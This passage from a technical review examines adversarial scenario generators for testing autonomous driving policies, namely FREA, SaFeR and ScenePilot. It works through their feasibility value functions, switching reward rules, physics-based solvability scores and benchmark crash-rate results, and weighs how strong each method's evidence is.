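Chen and colleagues instead use the learning method of Zheng and colleagues, called FISOR, which needs only recorded driving. One network learns an action value by fitting the target

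Q_h(s,a) ← (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

A second network learns V_h, which should match the lowest action value in each state. Searching all actions for that minimum would favour ones that nobody recorded, whose estimates may be far too low. FISOR therefore uses only recorded actions and minimises the average of

|τ − 1[u > 0]| u², where u = Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s)

The bracket is 1 when u is positive and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action value below the current estimate counts nine times as much as one above it, which pulls V_h toward the value of the best recorded action.

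The result can still be too pessimistic. In FREA, h is 18 when another vehicle is within 0.1 metres and −1 otherwise, and γ is 0.98. An action that leads to a collision on the next step has a value of 0.02 × (−1) + 0.98 × 18 = 17.6, while an action that stays safe has a value of −1. If the recorded drivers took each action half the time, the best fit is

V_h = 0.1 × 17.6 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.86

This value is positive, so the learned region excludes a state from which half the drivers escaped. The state would count as feasible only if the safe action made up about two thirds of the data. If h were 12 during a collision instead of 18, 57% would be enough, even though the exact definition depends only on the sign of h.

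Chen and colleagues chose these settings partly to bring the average of V_h close to zero. That balances the training data but isn't evidence that the boundary is in the right place. They acknowledge that the learned region is unstable when the settings change, and attribute this mainly to limited data.

Wang and Zhang measured FISOR's accuracy in a problem small enough for a grid, in which a car moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. FISOR labeled no unsafe state as safe, but it labeled 5.5% of the safe states as unsafe. This error is less harmful than the reverse in a controller but more harmful in testing, because it makes avoidable crashes from those states look unavoidable.

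The recorded drivers also limit what the feasible region can contain. If they always brake and never swerve, a state from which only swerving works will look infeasible. Chen and colleagues warn that data from one fixed driver reveal only a subset of the largest feasible region. They therefore collected 300,000 interactions, a third from each of two drivers in ordinary traffic and a third from one of those drivers facing a PPO-trained adversary. This dataset is broader than one from a single driver, but it still contains only two drivers' manoeuvres.

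### FREA

FREA's adversary earns reward for approaching a point on the target's route where the two paths could conflict. It gets a bonus of 15 for reaching that point and a penalty of 15 for hitting a bystander vehicle, but nothing for hitting the target. PPO trains it with an advantage that switches at the boundary of the region:

- If the target's current and next states are both feasible, use the adversary's own advantage.
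- Otherwise, use −A_h, where A_h is usually the change in the target's feasible value, V_h(s′) − V_h(s).

If a manoeuvre moves the target from −0.5 to 3, the adversary receives a reward of −3.5, regardless of its progress toward the conflict point. Chen and colleagues print the second case without the minus sign. This is probably a misprint, because it would reward the adversary for making crashes unavoidable, the opposite of their stated aim.

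The FREA paper compared three adversaries at intersections in two CARLA towns. The first was trained with plain PPO, the second received a fixed-scale penalty for making the target's state infeasible, and the third used FREA's switching rule. The table gives the distance between the two cars when the target's state first became infeasible on the way to a crash. A shorter distance suggests that the crash remained avoidable for longer.

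| Adversary | Crash rate, Town05 | Crash rate, Town02 | Distance, Town05 | Distance, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 37.5% | 30.0% | 10.6 m | 12.4 m |
| PPO with penalty | 11.3% | 24.3% | 9.1 m | 9.2 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 m | 4.9 m |

FREA still caused more near misses than ordinary traffic. But the distances are weak evidence because they are defined by the same learned region that constrained FREA's adversary during training. The fall in the crash rate is also ambiguous. Some of the crashes that no longer occurred were probably unavoidable, but others may have been real failures in states that the learned region wrongly excluded.

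Chen and colleagues also trained new drivers against the adversaries and tested them in ordinary traffic. In Town05, the driver trained against FREA crashed in 3% of runs, compared with 11% for one trained in ordinary traffic and 17% for one trained against the plain PPO adversary. In Town02, all three crashed in 39% or 40% of runs.

### SaFeR

Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, use the same feasible value function with a different generator. They repeat the warning about data from one fixed driver and collect 300,000 interactions using two driving models and two sources of traffic. Instead of training an adversary by reinforcement learning, they start with a transformer that has learned to predict human driving. At each step it assigns probabilities to 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. SaFeR keeps the 20 most probable ones for the adversarial car and gives each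 a score:

- the distance between the two cars on the next step, if the target would still be in the feasible region
- V_h + 50, if it would not

The car takes the action with the lowest score. Suppose one action brings it within 6 metres, another within 3 metres, and a third within 1 metre but makes the target infeasible, with V_h = 2.5. The scores are 6, 3 and 52.5, so the car takes the second action. If every candidate is infeasible, the car takes the one with the lowest V_h.

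Cui and colleagues tested each scenario in two ways. The conflict rate is the share of scenarios in which the adversarial car hits a car that replays its recorded path without reacting. The solution rate is the share of scenarios that a reactive planner can handle. The table shows results for 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. ADV-BMT is a generator without a feasibility constraint.

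| Generator | Conflict rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SaFeR without the region | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

Adding the region raised the solution rate by 34 points and lowered the conflict rate by only 6.6. The ranking was similar on a second dataset, nuPlan, where SaFeR had a solution rate of 80.1% and FREA 69.1%. These results are better evidence than FREA's own distances because the test uses a planner instead of the learned region. The test isn't fully independent, though, since the planner was also one of the two driving models that supplied the training data.

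A solution rate can also rise because the attack is weak. When SaFeR chose from 10 candidates instead of 20, the solution rate was 90.1%, but the conflict rate fell to 20.3%. A scenario that the planner solves also reveals no weakness in that planner. These tests show that a crash is avoidable in most of the scenarios, but they don't measure how often the scenarios would expose faults in a particular target policy.

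### Does the region depend on the driver?

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ScenePilot* that FREA's region depends on the controller. They argue that it mixes up what a particular driving system can recover from with what is physically possible, so a search inside the region can miss crashes that a better driver would have avoided.

FREA defines V_h* as a minimum over all policies, so replacing the target leaves the exact region unchanged. The smaller region that Zheng and colleagues define for a single policy does depend on the controller, but Chen and colleagues explicitly set out to avoid learning it.

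The objection has more force against the learned estimate. Two thirds of FREA's data came from a driver called Expert, which was also the target in its main tests. If neither Expert nor the second recorded driver could perform an escape manoeuvre, the network had no example of it. Ruan and colleagues don't measure how much of the true feasible region the estimate misses for this reason. To do that, they would need to run a planner that didn't supply the training data, starting from states the network classifies as infeasible.

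### A physics score from braking and steering limits

ScenePilot replaces the learned region with a formula. It starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances between vehicles, but removes the reaction time and assumes that both cars brake as hard as they can. For one car following another, the required gap is

d = max[v_r²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f), (v_r − v_f)²/(2(a_r − a_f))]

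where v is speed, a is maximum deceleration, and r and f stand for the rear and front cars. The first term compares where the two cars would stop. The second covers the case in which they come closest while both are still moving. Ruan and colleagues set a to 3 m/s² for the target and 4 m/s² for other vehicles. If the target follows at 15 m/s and the car in front is doing 10 m/s, the required gap is 37.5 − 12.5 = 25 metres.

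A similar formula applies sideways. The score also gives credit for the distance the car could move along the other axis before contact. If x and y are the remaining shortfalls, each as a share of the required gap, the score is

σ = 1 − √(x² + y²)

With a gap of 10 metres, x = 15/25 = 0.6, and σ is 0.4 if there is no sideways shortfall. Braking alone can't prevent contact along the road, but the cars can still pass side by side. With shortfalls of 0.8 and 0.7, σ is −0.06, and ScenePilot treats the state as physically unsolvable.

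The formula needs no driving data, but its boundary is approximate. Shortfalls of 0.6 in both directions give a score of 0.15, which counts as solvable even though the car has too little room to brake on either axis. The score also covers only two cars, so in a case scored as solvable, the escape may lead into a wall or a third vehicle.

Whether a crash counts as unavoidable also depends on the assumed braking limit. At 15 m/s, a deceleration of 3 m/s² gives a stopping distance of 37.5 metres, while the 6.5 m/s² used in *Teach-to-Crash* gives 17.3 metres before adding its safety margin. A driver 25 metres from a stationary car could stop in time under the second assumption but not the first.

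### A risk network trained as a critic

The physics score identifies situations that are solvable. To find those where the target is nevertheless likely to crash, ScenePilot trains a network Φ̂ by TD learning, as a critic without an actor. Its target is

y = C + γΦ̂(s′) + γF(s′) − F(s)

where C is 1 if a collision occurs on this step and 0 otherwise, γ is 0.95, and F(s) = κ/d(s), with d the distance to the nearest adversary and κ = 1. Since nearly every step has C = 0, the terms with F provide a signal whenever the cars move closer together or further apart.

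Suppose the distance falls from 10 to 5 metres without a collision, and the network gives 0.3 for the next state. The target is then

0 + 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.375

Over a whole episode, the F terms cancel except for −F at the starting state. The risk estimate is therefore Φ(s) = Φ̂(s) + F(s), which in this example is 0.375 + 0.1 = 0.475. Ordinary TD learning would give the same estimate. The risk in the next state is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and discounting it by 0.95 gives 0.475.

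The cancellation fails where the true risk is smaller than F, because Φ̂ would have to be negative and the network's output is always between 0 and 1. If d is in metres, a car waiting safely 2 metres from another therefore gets a risk of at least 0.5.

Collisions are so rare that Ruan and colleagues give training targets above 0.85 fifty times the normal weight. This keeps the network from predicting zero everywhere, but it inflates the estimates. If a state leads to an immediate collision 2% of the time and otherwise to safety, and distance plays no part, the best fit under this weighting is

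50 × 0.02 / (50 × 0.02 + 0.98) = 0.51

The output can still rank states by danger, but a tester shouldn't read it as a crash probability.

### Steering between the two signals

ScenePilot's adversary has a value network with two outputs, one for future risk and one for future physics scores. These give the advantages A_risk and A_phys. If the physics score is below a threshold ε in the current or next state, PPO uses A_phys, which favours actions that make the situation solvable again. Otherwise it uses A_risk. This rule is similar to FREA's switching rule, but uses the formula instead of the learned region.

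Checking each step catches violations that an average would hide. An episode with 95 steps scored 0.5 and five scored −1 averages 0.425, which would satisfy a constraint on the mean even though escape is impossible at those five steps.

During training, the required margin ε repeatedly rises through eight levels, from near 0 to 0.35. The crash rate fell as the margin grew, from 37.6% for margins between 0 and 0.1 to 10.7% between 0.2 and 0.3, and zero at 0.35.

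### Results on SafeBench

Ruan and colleagues trained the adversary against one driver, a SAC policy, on ten routes in each of eight SafeBench scenarios. They then replayed the resulting scenes with three drivers. ScenePilot's mean crash rate was 89.3%, compared with 83.1% for the next best method, ChatScene, which generates scenarios as code.

| Driver | ChatScene | ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 82.5% | 94.6% |
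| PPO | 81.1% | 88.5% |
| TD3 | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The advantage is largest for the type of driver that ScenePilot trained against and disappears for TD3. The rates also come from selected scenes, since Ruan and colleagues kept only the ten most dangerous runs from 3,000 training episodes on each route. ScenePilot had fewer physically unsolvable frames before its crashes than ChatScene did, but this comparison relies on ScenePilot's own physics score.

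All three drivers observe only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, forward speed, turning speed, and whether a vehicle is in front. They cannot detect a car approaching from the side, so a driver with full information might avoid a crash that no policy with these inputs could. The weakness is then in the choice of sensors, and retraining may not remove it.

#### The ablation

Ruan and colleagues tested the two signals by training adversaries with one signal at a time in two scenarios. The table shows crash rates averaged over the three drivers.

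| Scenario | Risk alone | Physics alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light running | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Right turn | 12% | 74% | 91% |

The low figures in the first column don't show that a learned risk estimate is a poor guide, because both single-signal versions used their signal only as a constraint while the adversary maximised a reward based on time to collision. "Risk alone" required the risk to stay below 1, which kept the adversary away from the states where the target was most likely to fail. In the full method, the adversary maximises risk instead.

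The gain of 17 or 18 points over physics alone is more relevant, but the full method also varied the physics threshold during training, while the physics-only version kept it at zero. A controlled test would keep the same physics constraint and change only the objective, from time to collision to learned risk. VCAT did include a value term in its objective, but that term added almost nothing to the crash rate on its own.

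#### Fine-tuning on the generated scenes

Ruan and colleagues then continued training the SAC driver on scenes from eight routes per scenario and tested it on the other two. The test scenes, about 40 per scenario, came from several generators. The mean crash rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2% after training on ScenePilot's scenes and to 13.4% after training on ChatScene's. Training on ScenePilot's scenes led to far fewer crashes than training on ChatScene's in lane changes (12.5% vs. 55%) and left turns (7.5% vs. 40%), but more in the scenarios with obstacles on a straight road (20% vs. 5%) and after a turn (17.5% vs. 2.5%).

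This result is also the best evidence that most of the original crashes were avoidable. A retrained policy with the same four-number input avoided them, perhaps by driving more cautiously in general.

The 7.2% probably makes the retrained driver look safer than it is. Long fine-tuning can teach the car to just stop, so Ruan and colleagues evaluated several saved versions and reported the one with the lowest crash rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They don't describe using a separate set of scenes to choose that version. They also fine-tuned a separate driver for each of the eight scenarios, and did not test whether one driver can learn them all or how the retrained drivers perform in ordinary traffic.

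#### Transfer to other driving systems

Ruan and colleagues generated 100 unprotected left turns against CARLA's built-in autopilot and replayed them with seven driving systems. More capable systems crashed much less often. KING, the comparison method, optimises the paths of other vehicles to cause a collision.

| Driving system | KING | ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Autopilot | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% |
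| TransFuser | 4% | 16% |
| BehaviorAgent | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 | 20% | 57% |
| SAC | 60% | 79% |
| PPO | 96% | 88% |

ScenePilot's average was 49%, compared with 38% for KING. AIM-BEV receives detailed scene information from the simulator, and TransFuser drives from raw sensor data, so the four-number input can't explain their crashes. Their 15 and 16 crashes in ScenePilot's scenes are the most promising candidates for real weaknesses. Confirming them would require showing, for each scene, an explicit escape path that begins only after the attack is visible.
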